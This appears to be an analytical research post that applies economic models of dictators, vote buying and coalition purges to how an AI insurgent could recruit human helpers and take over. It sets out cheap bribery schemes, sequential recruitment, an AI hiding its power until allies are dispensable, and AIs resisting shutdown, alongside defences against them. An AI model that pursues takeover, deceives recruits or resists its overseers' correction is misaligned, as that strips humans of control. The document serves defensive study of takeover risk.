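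Suppose each group earns 100 per period and would lose 10 by switching. With a discount factor of 0.9, p = 0.9, q = 0.5 and no patronage, the ruler can take about 13 from his own group and 23 from the other. His supporters pay 13 because they would pay 23 under a ruler from the other group. If removing him did not raise the group's risk of losing power, q would equal p and he could take nothing from his supporters.

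The groups' fears also reinforce each other. If A's cost of switching rises to 20, a ruler from B could take more from A, so A will tolerate more from its own ruler, who can now take 21. The ruler from A can also take more from B, so B's members fear him more and would let a ruler from their own group take 17 from them instead of 13, even though B's own economy hasn't changed.

A ruler can raise this fear deliberately. Padró i Miquel discusses Samuel Doe's Liberia, where ordinary members of Doe's Krahn group received none of the spoils but still defended his regime, because its atrocities against other groups had given them reason to fear retribution if it fell. A milder form of this fear exists in democracies, where a conservative voter may overlook a conservative politician's misconduct for fear of electing a liberal.

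Village politics in India offers a partial test of the idea that fear of rivals protects bad leaders. If the law reserves an office for one group, its members can replace a bad leader without handing the office to a rival group. Anderson and Francois therefore predict, in *Reservations and the Politics of Fear*, that reserving offices should improve governance, except where the favoured group is extremely powerful or extremely weak. They find this pattern in rural villages, which supports the idea, although losing a village council is much less serious than losing a state.

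*On Dictatorships* (Debs 2007) presents a more general model in which the ruler chooses whose fear to exploit. Citizens hold views along a line, and the ruler picks a policy on it. If enough people turn against him, an alternative regime takes over with its own policy.

Suppose the citizens are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the alternative regime would choose 0.5, and each person's loss is 100 times the square of their distance from the chosen policy. A ruler who needs only 20 per cent of them can choose 0.8 and rely on everyone from 0.8 upwards. The least committed of these supporters would lose 9 under the alternative, so the ruler can tax them 9 more than the alternative would. If he needs 40 per cent, he must move to 0.6, and the extra tax falls to 1. If he needs half or more, he has to adopt the alternative's policy, and the extra tax disappears. In every case he can raise the tax further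 by whatever each citizen would lose in an uprising.

A ruler who needs few supporters therefore gains from widening divisions. Debs suggests this is one reason corrupt rulers obstruct the media. Good information might bring people's views closer together, and their supporters would then have less to fear from a replacement.

### When the feared successor is an AI

Padró i Miquel's condition implies that fear of an AI takeover would protect existing rulers and that they could exploit it. Even a small risk can lead people to tolerate a lot of misconduct if the loss would be permanent. Suppose that removing a ruler would raise the chance of a takeover from zero to 1 per cent, and that a takeover would permanently cut people's income from 100 to 50. With a discount factor of 0.9, they would let their ruler take about 4.1 per period, compared with only about 0.4 if the AI's rule lasted one period.

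This calculation, which adapts the model to an AI, works only if people think removing their ruler makes an AI takeover more likely. If they could replace him in an orderly election without weakening their defences, he couldn't use the AI as an excuse. They also have to see the AI as dangerous, because people who consider it harmless won't support a bad government to keep it out. If the AI works through a human sponsor, they may not recognise it as a contender for power.

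Whether rulers would respond to the threat of an AI takeover by dividing people depends on whom people expect the AI to harm. In Debs's model, the ruler relies on extremists because they fear the alternative regime more than moderates do. He contrasts this with a model by Alesina and Spolaore in which the alternative is equally good or bad for everyone, and the ruler does best by reducing divisions. If people expect a takeover to harm everyone about equally, leaders who use the threat to gain support have a similar reason to bring people together. If some groups expect an AI to favour their rivals, leaders can use that fear to gain support, as Debs's ruler does.

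### People left out of the present order

Both sources of loyalty are weak among people who get little from the present ruler. In the selectorate model, everyone outside the leader's coalition backs the challenger, because they receive no private goods and have no place in the coalition to lose. The challenger fills all but one of the W places in his own coalition with these outsiders, who will join for very little. But he must also win over one member of the leader's coalition, and the leader gives her coalition just enough to prevent this.

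An AI might have to pay outsiders more than a human challenger would, because they receive public goods, such as roads and courts, that they would keep under another human leader but could lose under an AI. Suppose these goods are worth 0.1 per period and an AI takeover would end them from the next period onwards. With a discount factor of 0.8, outsiders who understood this would ask for at least 0.4 in advance. If they received no public goods, or didn't believe the AI would end them, they would ask for almost nothing.

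Outsiders can sometimes bring down a ruler without an insider's help. *Leader Survival, Revolutions, and the Nature of Government Finance* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2010) adds revolution to the theory. In this version, leaders can prevent revolution by providing more public goods, which gives the excluded more to lose, or by restricting the freedom of assembly, transparency and free press that help revolutionaries coordinate.

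Against an AI, these restrictions could backfire. In the counteroffer example, defenders could outbid an insurgent only if they learned of its offer in time, and they would probably learn less in a country without a free press. The restrictions would also remove some of the public goods that give outsiders a reason to reject the AI's offer.

### Rival factions with access to the same AI

Fear usually works against an insurgent because frightened people stay with the ruler they know. It can work in an insurgent's favour when two factions, such as rival governments or rival parties within a country, each fear that the other will ally with it first. Neither faction wants the AI to take over, but losing to an enemy allied with the AI might be worse than joining the AI.

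The following payoffs to one faction illustrate the problem.

| | The rival stays out | The rival allies with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The faction stays out | 10 | 0 |
| The faction allies with the AI | 6 | 3 |

This is a stag hunt, so each faction stays out if it is confident that its rival will stay out too. With these numbers, a faction prefers to ally if it thinks the chance that its rival will ally is above 57 per cent. If a sole ally would get 9 instead of 6, that threshold falls to 25 per cent.

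The risk of being dropped makes an alliance less tempting. Suppose both factions expect the AI to discard its allies, so that a sole ally gets 1 and joint allies get 0.5 each. A faction now stays out unless it thinks its rival is at least 95 per cent likely to ally. But this deterrent depends on both factions recognising the danger. If one faction expects betrayal but knows that its rival trusts the AI, it may still ally because 0.5 is better than nothing.

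Padró i Miquel does not consider AI, but his model describes a similar trap, in which each group supports an exploiter of its own because the other group's exploiter would be worse. His rulers belong to an ethnic group and can't change their identity, so supporters from that group can believe the rulers will favour them. But an AI has no such tie to a faction. A faction that trained the AI might think it had created such a tie, but as Rendall and colleagues point out, a system's good behaviour in training is compatible with many goals.

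The groups in his model can also escape mutual fear if they are patient enough. In one equilibrium, each group removes its own ruler whenever he steals from anybody, including members of the other group. Both groups then do as well as possible, and the arrangement lasts because a single failure to remove a ruler who steals returns them to mutual fear. The equivalent would be for each human faction to remove any of its own leaders who made a deal with the AI. But everybody in the model can see what a ruler takes, whereas factions would need some way to detect each other's secret deals with the AI.

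## Buying people off one at a time without holding office

In the counteroffer example, the insurgent had to buy a whole group and pay in advance. An insurgent that deals with people separately might pay much less. Economists have studied buyers who do this without taxes, police or subjects. Most of these buyers are companies that want to keep out a competitor or lobbyists who want to win a vote.

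Their models depend on externalities, the effects of one person's choice on other people. Each person who sells to the buyer makes things worse for those who refuse. Someone who refuses may suffer that harm anyway and also miss the payment, so the buyer doesn't need a police force. Segal (1999), in *Contracting with Externalities*, shows that if the buyer can make each person's deal depend on the others' replies, it can threaten anyone who refuses with the harshest possible outcome.

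### Three officials and a takeover

Suppose an insurgent needs help from two of three officials, so any two of them can stop it by refusing. A takeover would leave each official 10 units worse off. For now, assume that the insurgent can see who helps and that everyone trusts it to pay.

The insurgent could offer two officials slightly more than 10 each for their help and the third nothing. Both accept whatever they expect the others to do, because the payment covers the most they could lose by helping. The insurgent pays about 20 for a takeover that does 30 of damage, so it would go ahead even if it valued the takeover at only 25. *Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2004) proves that no smaller sum guarantees success if the insurgent offers fixed payments for helping.

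This pattern of generous offers to some people and almost nothing to others is what economists usually mean by "divide and conquer". Chan, in *Weight-ranked divide-and-conquer contracts*, finds it in a large class of similar problems. A buyer who can't count on favourable expectations does best to rank people and make accepting the clear choice for the first person, then for the second given that the first will accept, and so on.

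The insurgent can pay far less if each official expects the others to help. Suppose it offers each of the three officials 1 for helping. An official who expects the other two to help can't prevent the takeover, so he is better off taking the money. All three accept, and each ends up 9 worse off. But in another equilibrium, one official takes the money and the other two refuse. The takeover then fails, and neither of the two will switch, because the takeover would then succeed and he would lose 10 in return for a payment of 1.

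Uncertainty about the officials' losses can also make certain success cheaper. Suppose each official's loss is private and equally likely to be anything between 0 and 10. An insurgent that approaches only two officials must offer each of them 10 to be sure of both. If it approaches all three, each official's help is decisive only when exactly one of the others helps, which is less likely. Scaled to this example, the necessary payment in *Collusion-Proof Vote Buying* is just under 3 each, or about 8.9 in total. This is enough even if the officials settle on the equilibrium that is worst for the insurgent.

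### Paying only for decisive help

Dal Bó's best-known result requires a more complicated offer. The insurgent promises each official 0.01 for helping, plus another 10 if the takeover would have failed without his help.

| Other officials who help | Payoff from refusing | Payoff from helping |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.01 |
| One | 0 | −10 + 10.01 = 0.01 |
| Both | −10 | −10 + 0.01 = −9.99 |

Each official is always better off by 0.01 for helping, so all three help. Only two were needed, so no single official's help is decisive and the insurgent never owes the 10. It pays 0.03 in total, while the officials together lose 30 from the takeover. If one official could decide alone, the insurgent would have to pay 10 for the same takeover.

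Like the ruler's counteroffer, this offer relies on a large payment that nobody ever collects, so an insurgent could have this advantage without holding office. The insurgent must still convince the officials that it could pay about 20, because if only two of them helped, both would be decisive.

In an earlier version of the paper, Dal Bó (2000) considers what happens if people ignore any set of promises that adds up to more than the buyer would gain. Suppose three officials would lose 4, 10 and 12, and the buyer would gain 15. The buyer could afford to compensate only the first two, who would lose 14 between them. That is enough to win all three officials' support for almost nothing, provided everyone knows all the offers. A buyer in this position benefits from looking rich or eager, whereas an ordinary customer would rather hide his eagerness.

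The result holds for committees of any size and for any voting rule except unanimity. This weakens the earlier suggestion that defenders could protect themselves by requiring more people's consent. If 90 out of 100 officials had to agree instead of 51, the insurgent would have to credibly promise 900 instead of 510, but it would still pay almost nothing.

Dal Bó suggests that offers like these may help explain why political favours seem so cheap. He cites Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder (2003), in which the benefits to certain American interest groups averaged around 10,000 times what they spent. That is weak evidence for this mechanism, since we can't tell from a large return what anyone promised a decisive legislator.

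### Approaching people in turn

Someone can also buy help cheaply by approaching people one after another. In a model by Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley (1991), which Segal and Whinston developed further in 2000, an established seller faces a more efficient competitor. The competitor will enter the market only if enough customers are free to buy from it, so the seller pays customers to sign exclusive contracts. Economists call this seller the incumbent, but it can't tax or punish its customers. Its main advantage is that it can make offers before the competitor arrives.

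*Naked exclusion in the lab* (Boone, Müller and Suetens, 2011) has a version with two customers. If both refuse to sign, the competitor enters, each customer gets 500 and the seller gets 50. If either signs, the competitor stays out, each customer gets 165 plus any payment he has accepted, and the seller gets 500 minus what it pays. Before any payment, each customer loses 335 when the competitor stays out.

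The seller can't afford to pay both customers 335, but it needs only one to sign and can afford to pay that one 336. If it approaches the customers in turn, it can pay even less. The first customer knows that if he refuses, the seller will offer 336 to the second, who will accept. The first would then be left with 165, so he signs for 1 or even for nothing.

Segal (2003), in *Coordination and discrimination in contracting with externalities*, treats such problems more generally, including cases where the buyer can't steer people towards the equilibrium it prefers or must offer everyone the same terms. The outcome in these cases depends on whether people become more or less eager to deal when others do. In the exclusive-contract example they become more eager, because once one customer has signed, the other gains nothing by refusing.

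Chen and Zápal (2019), in *Sequential Vote Buying*, study a political leader who approaches committee members in turn. They compare promises that fall due only if the leader calls a vote with money that the leader pays immediately. Applied to the three officials, and assuming that everyone is patient, their model gives these results:

| Insurgent's gain from the takeover | With promises | With immediate payment |
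|---|---|---|
| Below 10 | Fails | Fails |
| Between 10 and 20 | Fails | Succeeds for about 10 |
| Above 20 | Succeeds for almost nothing | Succeeds for almost nothing |

Suppose the gain is 15. If the first official refused, the insurgent would need both of the others, which would cost 20, so it would give up. The first official is therefore indispensable and demands 10. Promising him this leaves the insurgent only 5 to gain, so it wouldn't pay the third official 10 if the second refused. The second official is therefore indispensable too and also demands 10, so the attempt fails.

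Paying the first official immediately weakens the second official's position. The insurgent can't recover that 10, so it still has 15 to gain and would pay the third official 10 if the second refused. The second official knows this and will accept a payment of almost nothing. Chen and Zápal take their names for these two stages from Genicot and Ray (2006): the temptation phase, in which the buyer has to compensate people fully, and the exploitation phase, in which it can pay them almost nothing.

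In both versions, a buyer with more to gain pays the same or less. But as in the counteroffer example, an insurgent that values control enormously may lack the money. If so, it couldn't convince the first official that it could buy the other two.

### How people respond in the laboratory

Boone and colleagues tested the exclusive-contract game on 198 students at the University of Copenhagen in 2010. Each group had one seller and two customers, and participants played 20 rounds with changing partners. The rules for how the seller could make offers differed between groups.

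| Seller's offers | Predicted exclusion rate | Observed exclusion rate | Predicted cost to the seller | Average cost when exclusion succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal, to both at once | 0–100% | 53% | 0–450 | 286 |
| Possibly unequal, to both at once | 100% | 59% | 0–336 | 254 |
| In turn, with the first offer public | 100% | 81% | 0–1 | 248 |
| In turn, with the size of the first offer secret | 100% | 74% | 0–1 | 261 |

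Approaching customers in turn worked better than approaching them together, but it was still costly. When the first offer was public, the customers approached first rejected every offer of 35 or less. They accepted 43 per cent of offers between 36 and 135, and 63 per cent of those between 136 and 235. Sellers seem to have expected this and offered them 182 on average. Once the first customer had signed, the average offer to the second fell to about 6.

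After the first customer had refused, the second would gain for certain by accepting more than 335, but second customers still refused between 25 and 30 per cent of such offers. Boone and colleagues compare this behaviour with the ultimatum game, in which one person proposes how to divide some money and the other can reject the proposal, leaving both with nothing. People often reject small shares, perhaps because they resent them. Officials might refuse a small bribe for the same reason, which would be a problem for an insurgent relying on offers of 0.01.

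Letting sellers make unequal offers simultaneously did not significantly increase exclusion. About 27 per cent of offer pairs followed the divide-and-conquer pattern, in which one customer was offered more than 335. These pairs earned sellers 119 on average, compared with 183 for other pairs. Sellers did better by making two middling offers and hoping that the customers would fail to coordinate.

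Past success at resisting may also matter. In earlier sessions, participants first played the game with equal offers, and customers often kept the market open to the competitor. When sellers then approached customers one at a time, exclusion increased only if the size of the first offer was secret. Boone and colleagues suggest that the earlier rounds had raised people's expectations.

Whether talking helps people depends on the game the offers create. *Divide and Conquer* (Posner, Spier and Vermeule, 2010) classifies the tactic using the stag hunt and the repeated prisoners' dilemma, in which each person would gain in the short run by letting the others down. Equal offers below 335 put the two customers in a stag hunt, so talking can reassure them. Dal Bó's offer creates a prisoners' dilemma, so an official who has promised his colleagues to refuse it still gains by breaking his promise.

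The experiments in *Naked Exclusion* (Landeo and Spier, 2009) fit part of this account. Letting customers communicate reduced exclusion and led sellers to offer more when sellers had to make everyone the same offer. When sellers could make unequal offers, communication led them to divide and conquer, and exclusion was more likely than with equal offers. Boone and colleagues note that unequal offers didn't make exclusion more likely when customers couldn't communicate. A buyer may therefore need to divide people openly only when they could otherwise organise.

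*Exclusive Dealing and Market Foreclosure* (Landeo and Spier, 2012), a follow-up, added a participant who played the competitor. Messages between the competitor and the customers helped the customers coordinate on letting the competitor in. In a takeover, defenders who can contact the people an insurgent might approach could similarly help those people coordinate.

These experiments are better evidence about prices than about trust, because the experimenters enforced every contract and nobody had to wonder whether the seller would pay. The participants were also students playing for small sums.

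### What protects the targets

Unanimity is the simplest defence against Dal Bó's offer. If all three officials must help, each is always decisive, and the insurgent has to pay 30. Dal Bó also considers letting the officials change the rule to unanimity after they have heard the offers. The lowest price is then 30 if any one official can demand the change, 20 if two must agree to it, and 10 if all three must. The drawback of unanimity is that one person can block good proposals as well as bad ones.

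Another defence is for the officials to make a binding agreement beforehand that anyone who refuses to help receives 5 from each of his colleagues. If they all refuse, the payments cancel out. But the insurgent must now pay at least 30, because each official gives up 10 by helping even when his help isn't decisive. The officials need enough money to make the agreement believable and some means of enforcing it. Dal Bó suggests that political parties can enforce it.

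Personal penalties work better than collective ones. A president might threaten to dismiss the whole committee if it approves a bad proposal, but this only increases the loss that the insurgent promises to cover for a decisive official, and the insurgent still never has to pay. A penalty for each person who helps, whatever the outcome, is harder to avoid. If each helper would need 3 to make up for the risk of prison, the insurgent's lowest price rises from almost zero to 9.

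Secret votes can help too. An insurgent that sees only the result can't tell who was decisive, so the price of certain success returns to 20. But the public also can't identify and punish those who helped. In Dal Bó's model, secrecy is the better protection when the personal loss from being seen to help is less than twice the loss from the decision itself.

A rival bidder can also stop the purchase from being nearly free, as the defenders did with their counteroffer in the earlier example. But a rival that expects to lose may not bid if making an offer costs something.

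Cason and Mui (2012) ran an experiment on leaders who take from some people and share part of the proceeds with others to buy their support. Repeated dealings alone were far from sufficient to deter this. They would be even less of a deterrent to a takeover, because the targets would have no later round in which to retaliate.

### When no court will enforce the deal

A bargain to help overthrow the existing authorities would normally be illegal, so neither side could enforce it in court. This especially weakens Dal Bó's offer because the large payment is due only after the takeover, which brings back the commitment problem. Dal Bó assumes that people believe the buyer and suggests reputation as the reason. A large corporation, for example, may have to deal with one legislature after another, which gives it a reason to keep its promises. An insurgent seeking lasting control has less reason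 to protect its reputation because it needs to win only once.

Suppose an official thinks there is a probability d that his help will be decisive and a probability h that the insurgent would then pay the promised 10. He helps only if he also receives a certain payment of at least

10 × d × (1 − h).

If he trusts the insurgent completely, this is zero. If he doesn't believe its promise at all, he wants 2 when he thinks his help has a 20 per cent chance of being decisive, and the full 10 when he is sure it will be. So even an insurgent nobody trusts might buy help cheaply from people who think the takeover will probably happen without them. But it can't rely on people thinking that, whereas a believable version of Dal Bó's offer works whatever they expect.

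If the insurgent pays in advance, the official doesn't have to trust it, but he could take the money and then refuse to help. Chen and Zápal avoid this problem by assuming that anyone who accepts an offer gives the leader control of his vote. Without that assumption, an insurgent that pays the first official 10 may get nothing in return. The exchange is easier if the help is a single visible act that the insurgent can pay for on the spot. It is harder if the official has to stay loyal for months, or if he must hide his help so well that the insurgent can't see it either.

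Illegal offers also have to be secret, which weakens some forms of divide-and-rule. Miklós-Thal and Shaffer (2017), in *Private contracting with externalities*, find that divide-and-conquer offers can't arise in equilibrium if each person sees only his own offer and a surprising offer doesn't change his beliefs about the other offers. Divide-and-conquer works because people who receive little know that the buyer has already secured somebody else. Landeo and Spier (2007) report in the working-paper version of their experiments that secret offers reduced the seller's power to exclude a competitor profitably.

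Boone and colleagues found that secrecy had no significant effect, but they hid only the size of the first offer. The second customer still knew whether the first had signed. An insurgent might likewise lose little by hiding its prices, but it would lose more by hiding that it had recruited anyone. Dal Bó's offer doesn't have this weakness, since each official does better by helping, whatever the others receive, but it needs the most trust.

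The models also leave out the risk that someone will report the offer. In Chen and Zápal's game, a refusal only sends the leader to the next person, but in reality it might end the attempt. If each person approached has an independent 10 per cent chance of alerting the defenders, an insurgent has a 27 per cent chance of exposure after approaching three people and a 65 per cent chance after approaching ten. The cheapest schemes increase this risk because they involve recruiting more people than necessary, so that nobody is decisive. *Collusion-Proof Vote Buying* uses the union leader Jimmy Hoffa as an example of successful bribery, but a jury convicted him of jury tampering in 1964 after an associate, Edward Partin, informed on him.

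Some deals that would help an insurgent might be legal, however. Courts enforce many exclusive contracts, partly because such contracts can encourage manufacturers to invest. Each contract may look harmless even if many of them together would shut out every alternative. Boone and colleagues see no efficiency reason for a company to approach customers in turn, so they argue that competition authorities should be on high alert when a company staggers its exclusive contracts over time. An AI that obtained help through ordinary commercial contracts could rely on the defenders' own courts to enforce them, unless somebody noticed their combined effect.

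## Promising rewards after victory

An insurgent that can't pay its helpers in advance has to promise to reward them after it wins. One reason to doubt such promises, from selectorate theory, is that a new leader may drop the people who helped him. In two other models of what could stop him, supporters can rely on a promise only while they can still harm the person who made it.

### A leader whom his supporters can depose

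Myerson (2008), in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, imagines an island that yields its ruler revenue of R each year. A leader becomes ruler by defeating the previous ruler in battle. He must then defeat challengers, who arrive λ times a year on average. Each battle costs each of his captains c, and they get their reward only if they win.

A leader with n captains defeats a rival with m captains with probability p = nˢ/(nˢ + mˢ), where s measures how much numbers matter. With s = 1.5, a leader with twice as many captains as his rival wins about 74 per cent of the time. If everyone discounts future income at a rate of ρ per year, a captain fights only for a promised yearly income of at least

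c(ρ + λ)/p.

A ruler who pays y to each of n captains keeps the rest of the revenue, and his position is worth

V = (R − ny)/(ρ + λ(1 − p)).

The bottom line of this fraction combines his impatience with his yearly risk of losing a battle.

In Myerson's example, R = 90, c = 5, ρ = 0.05, λ = 0.2 and s = 1.5, so a challenger arrives every five years on average. Suppose every leader has 30 captains. Each captain then needs 2.5 a year, which leaves the ruler 15 a year and makes his position worth 100. But once he is in power, he could pay them nothing and keep the whole 90 a year until the next challenger defeats him, which would be worth R/(ρ + λ), or 360. Captains who foresee this won't fight for him.

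Whether a leader can do better depends on what happens when he cheats someone. Myerson calls a leader absolute if his captains have no contact with one another, so that only the captain he cheats will react. A leader with a court brings his captains together, so they all learn of any broken promise. In a weak court they can only refuse to fight in the next battle, while in a strong court they can bring him down immediately.

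| Type of leader | What happens if he cheats a captain | Condition for a believable promise | Strongest rival against whom he can recruit anyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | That captain stops fighting for him | Paying all n captains is worth at least as much to him as paying any smaller number | About 12 captains |
| With a weak court | Nobody fights for him in the next battle | V is at least R/(ρ + λ), here 360 | About 16 captains |
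| With a strong court | He falls immediately | V is at least 0 | About 38 captains |

In this example, if leaders with strong courts can choose how many captains to recruit before a battle, they all choose 30. Against rivals of that size, an absolute leader or one with a weak court can't recruit anybody. A leader therefore gains by giving his supporters the means to depose him, even though he then has to pay them five sixths of his revenue.

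In this model, an AI takeover would remove the ruler's reasons to keep its promises. Humans could no longer depose the AI, so its helpers could not act as a strong court. The AI would also face no later challengers, so it would not care whether anyone fought for it again. If challengers arrived once in a thousand years instead of once in five, the limit for a weak court under Myerson's formula would fall from 16 captains to 2, and with no challengers it would be zero.

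The AI could recruit more people by giving them the power to remove it, but its control would then be reversible, so it would not have achieved a takeover. It might instead answer to a court of other AIs, but Myerson notes that courtiers may not mind if a leader cheats people they regard as outsiders. Human helpers would be safe only if the other AIs took a broken promise to a human as a warning that the leader might cheat them too.

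Secrecy makes the problem worse. An insurgent that keeps its recruits apart, so that no recruit can expose the others, is in the position of an absolute leader. For the same reason, Myerson suggests that a clandestine group such as al-Qaeda may depend on a secure base where activists can meet their leaders. An absolute leader who can easily replace his captains also has to pay each new one in advance. The payment equals the captain's income over the average time between challenges, which is five years' pay in the example. An insurgent without revenue can't make this payment, so it can still only promise rewards after victory.

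These results assume that supporters understand the leader's incentives. Myerson treats tyrants who turned on their own courtiers, such as Stalin, as exceptions whose early supporters failed to foresee what they would do. An AI that could deceive people about its intentions might recruit supporters in the same way.

Defenders may have a different weakness if they govern themselves as equals. A single leader can offer a new captain just enough to make him fight, but a group of equals must give each new member a full share, so it prefers to stay small. Against a rival with 30 captains, the group in Myerson's example would choose to have only 22 members, which gives it about a 39 per cent chance of winning.

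### Allies who may remove one another

Victorious allies may also expel some of their own members so that fewer people share the spoils. *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2006) studies which coalitions can survive this threat when nobody can make a binding promise. Its model is separate from the kleptocracy model.

Each person has a fixed amount of power. Any group with more power than everyone else combined can permanently exclude the rest, and its members can then do the same to one another. The purges continue until no group strong enough to carry out another one wants to.

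Suppose three people have powers of 3, 4 and 5. Any two of them could exclude the third, but the stronger of the two would then exclude the weaker. The weaker one expects this and refuses to take part. No one person can beat the other two either, so all three stay together.

If the player with strength 5 grows to 8, it outweighs the other two combined, so it no longer needs either of them and excludes both. Its earlier cooperation was not evidence of loyalty, because at 5 it had nothing to gain from a purge.

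| Powers at the start | Who remains |
|---|---|
| 3, 4, 5 | All three |
| 3, 4, 8 | Only the 8 |
| 2, 3, 4, 8 | The 2, 3 and 4 |
| 3, 4, 5, 10 | The 3, 4 and 5 |
| 2, 4, 7, 10 | The 4, 7 and 10 |
| 3, 4, 5, 10, 20 | All five |

Making purges harder doesn't always protect the weak. Suppose three members have power 3, 4 and 5. If a group needs more than two thirds of the total power to exclude the rest, the strongest member can no longer remove the second strongest once the two are alone. They can therefore trust each other, and they use their combined power to exclude the weakest.

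Acemoglu and colleagues use the last row of the table to interpret Stalin's Politburo, the highest ruling body of the Soviet Union. Of the 40 members appointed between 1919 and 1952, only 12 survived through 1952, and the Politburo itself ordered 17 of the deaths. Stalin is the 20 and his security chief, Lavrentiy Beria, is the 10. When Stalin died in 1953, Beria became the most powerful man in the country, but his colleagues overthrew him within four months and had him executed. This fits the model, in which the 3, 4 and 5 are safe together once the 20 is gone and can remove the 10. But the economists chose the numbers to match the story, so the case illustrates the theory but does not test it.

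For an AI's allies, the growth from 5 to 8 is the important case. Suppose the 3 and the 4 are human factions and the 5 is an AI that will soon reach 8. Together, the two factions could still remove the AI today, but the 4 would then remove the 3, so the weaker faction loses whether it acts or waits. If the weaker faction considers both losses equally bad, it will prefer to wait, and the AI will reach 8 without making any offers. This extends the original model, in which power doesn't change.

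The factions could escape if laws or institutions protected the faction with a power of 3 after the AI was gone. That faction would also help if it thought that losing to the AI would be much worse than losing to the faction with a power of 4. Another possibility, shown in the third row of the table, is to add a small faction with a power of 2. This creates a group of three human factions that are safe together and can outweigh even an AI with a power of 8. Their combined power is 9, so they would be too late once the AI's power exceeded that.

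All of this requires allies to know how powerful the AI is. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein gives several reasons why they may not. Test scores don't translate into chances of winning a conflict, and there have been no earlier wars between humans and AIs to learn from. An AI could also hide its strength until it no longer needed its allies.

### Could an AI bind itself?

Recruits can usually examine a human rebel's past. They may know how he treated earlier followers, and some may be his relatives or old comrades. An AI that has never held power has no record of sharing it. Its developer might also retrain or replace it before the reward was due, and nothing would oblige a later version to keep the promise.

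An AI might be able to promise rewards more credibly than a dictator can. Nobody can read a dictator's mind, but people may eventually be able to inspect an AI closely enough to learn what it intends to do. Goldstein emphasises that this is difficult because training produces strategies that nobody wrote down. Even if it became possible, the AI's developers would usually be best placed to do it. An inspection that reassured a recruit about his reward would also reveal the planned takeover to anyone else who inspected the AI in the same way.

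An AI that controlled enormous resources after victory might also be able to make a few thousand helpers rich at almost no cost to itself, whereas a human ruler gives up a large part of his revenue to keep his captains. This makes payment more plausible if the AI has even a slight reason to pay. But if it has no such reason, it would save a little by cheating, and nothing in Myerson's model would deter it. Recruits would have to rely on its goodwill, which is hard to do with a system that has deceived everyone else to win.

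An insurgent AI therefore seems less able than most human leaders to commit itself to keeping promises, at least with current ways of inspecting AI systems. It would do better to offer helpers something they could keep without its cooperation, such as money in advance or independent control of a weapon. Recruiting other AIs raises the same problem. They might agree to a takeover only if each would have enough power afterwards to defend its share.

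### Bargains between AIs and humans

Commitment problems can also prevent an AI and the defenders from reaching a peaceful settlement. Goldstein analyses this with a standard model of war, in which two sides dispute some resources and war would destroy part of them. There is therefore always a division that both sides prefer to fighting. They may still fight if they disagree about who would win, or if one side can't trust the other to keep the agreement later.

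This makes a growing AI hard to trust. Suppose it has a 30 per cent chance of winning a war this year and a 90 per cent chance next year. Resources are worth 1 each year, fighting would destroy a fifth of them, and the winner of a war this year gets what remains in both years. Humans who fight now can expect 0.56 per year, or 1.12 in total.

If humans wait, the AI will only have to leave them 0.08 next year, which is what they could then expect from fighting. Even if it gave them everything this year, they would end up with only 1.08 in total, so they fight now. A binding promise to give humans 0.6 each year would be better for both sides. Humans would get 1.2, and the AI would get 0.8 instead of the 0.48 it can expect from war.

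Goldstein thinks AI development could produce unusually large and sudden shifts of this kind, especially if AI systems help to improve their successors. Some bargains would themselves shift power. An AI that agrees to an off switch weakens its position in every later negotiation, and humans weaken theirs if they allow the AI to improve itself. Goldstein therefore recommends slowing the growth of AI capabilities and measuring them better. His more unusual suggestions include giving AIs a territory of their own, perhaps in Antarctica, or a share in democratic politics.

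Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose a legal remedy in *AI Rights for Human Safety*. Under current law, a company can switch off or reprogram a misaligned AI that it owns, which gives the AI a reason to resist. They describe the result as a prisoners' dilemma. To illustrate, suppose each side gets 3 if neither attacks and 1 if both do, while a side that attacks alone gets 5 and its victim gets 0. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Threatening an AI with further punishment adds little deterrence because it already expects humans to switch it off.

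An agreement between humans and AIs not to destroy each other wouldn't help, because if one side broke it, the other wouldn't be around to sue. Salib and Goldstein also don't think that giving AIs a right not to be switched off would solve the problem, because humans could withdraw it later. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI adds that even if AIs found such rights credible, the rights would remove only some versions of the dilemma.

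Salib and Goldstein instead want to let AIs own property, make contracts and sue. Humans and AIs could then make many small exchanges that ordinary courts can enforce, such as computing power in return for a medical discovery. An attack would end this trade. If trade is worth 0.5 per period to each side, and both have a discount factor of 0.9, it raises the value of lasting peace by 5, to 8, compared with 5 from a surprise attack. With a discount factor of 0.5, peace is worth only 4, so attacking is still tempting.

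Even in the favourable case, where trade turns the dilemma into a stag hunt, a side that expects an attack does better by attacking too. Peace therefore still depends on each side's confidence that the other won't attack. It also depends on humans having something to sell. Salib and Goldstein argue that people could retain a comparative advantage, so that an AI might leave some work to them even if it could do everything better, because its time was worth more elsewhere. But even if an AI gained from trading with people, it could gain more from taking the land, energy and computers they use.

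The proposal has another drawback when the AI is a potential insurgent. Property rights would let the AI build up money to pay helpers in advance, which it otherwise could not afford to do.

### Rewarding AIs that stay out of a takeover

Defenders could also promise future rewards to misaligned AIs that work safely or reveal a planned takeover. *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* considers how to make such promises believable to AIs that aren't yet powerful enough to take over on their own.

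Suppose joining a takeover gives an AI a 5 per cent chance of a prize worth 100, and staying out is worth nothing without a reward. A promised reward of 10 is enough to keep the AI out if it thinks humans are more than 50 per cent likely to deliver it. A promised reward of 50 is enough if it thinks they are more than 10 per cent likely to. If the AI's chance of winning the prize rose to 40 per cent, even a certain reward of 10 would be too small. An AI that would be satisfied with modest resources is much easier to persuade with a reward than one that wants everything.

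A recruit's chance of receiving the promised reward also depends on the risk of betrayal. An AI asked by another AI to join a takeover has the same reasons to distrust the leader as a human helper would. Defenders only need to offer something more attractive than an uncertain share of the spoils.

Current law doesn't let an AI sue a company that breaks its promise. Under the proposal, the company therefore signs contracts with several people the AI trusts. Each of them publicly recommends that the AI cooperate, and in return the company owes them a payment if the AI behaves well and would spend the money acceptably. They promise the AI to spend the money as it asks. If the company refuses to pay, they can sue.

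In Myerson's terms, these people are a small court that can punish the company for cheating. The AI still has to trust them, because no law would stop them from keeping the money. It can reduce this risk by choosing people in several countries. A related scheme by Stastny, Järviniemi and Shlegeris (2025) uses a chartered trust to hold the rewards.

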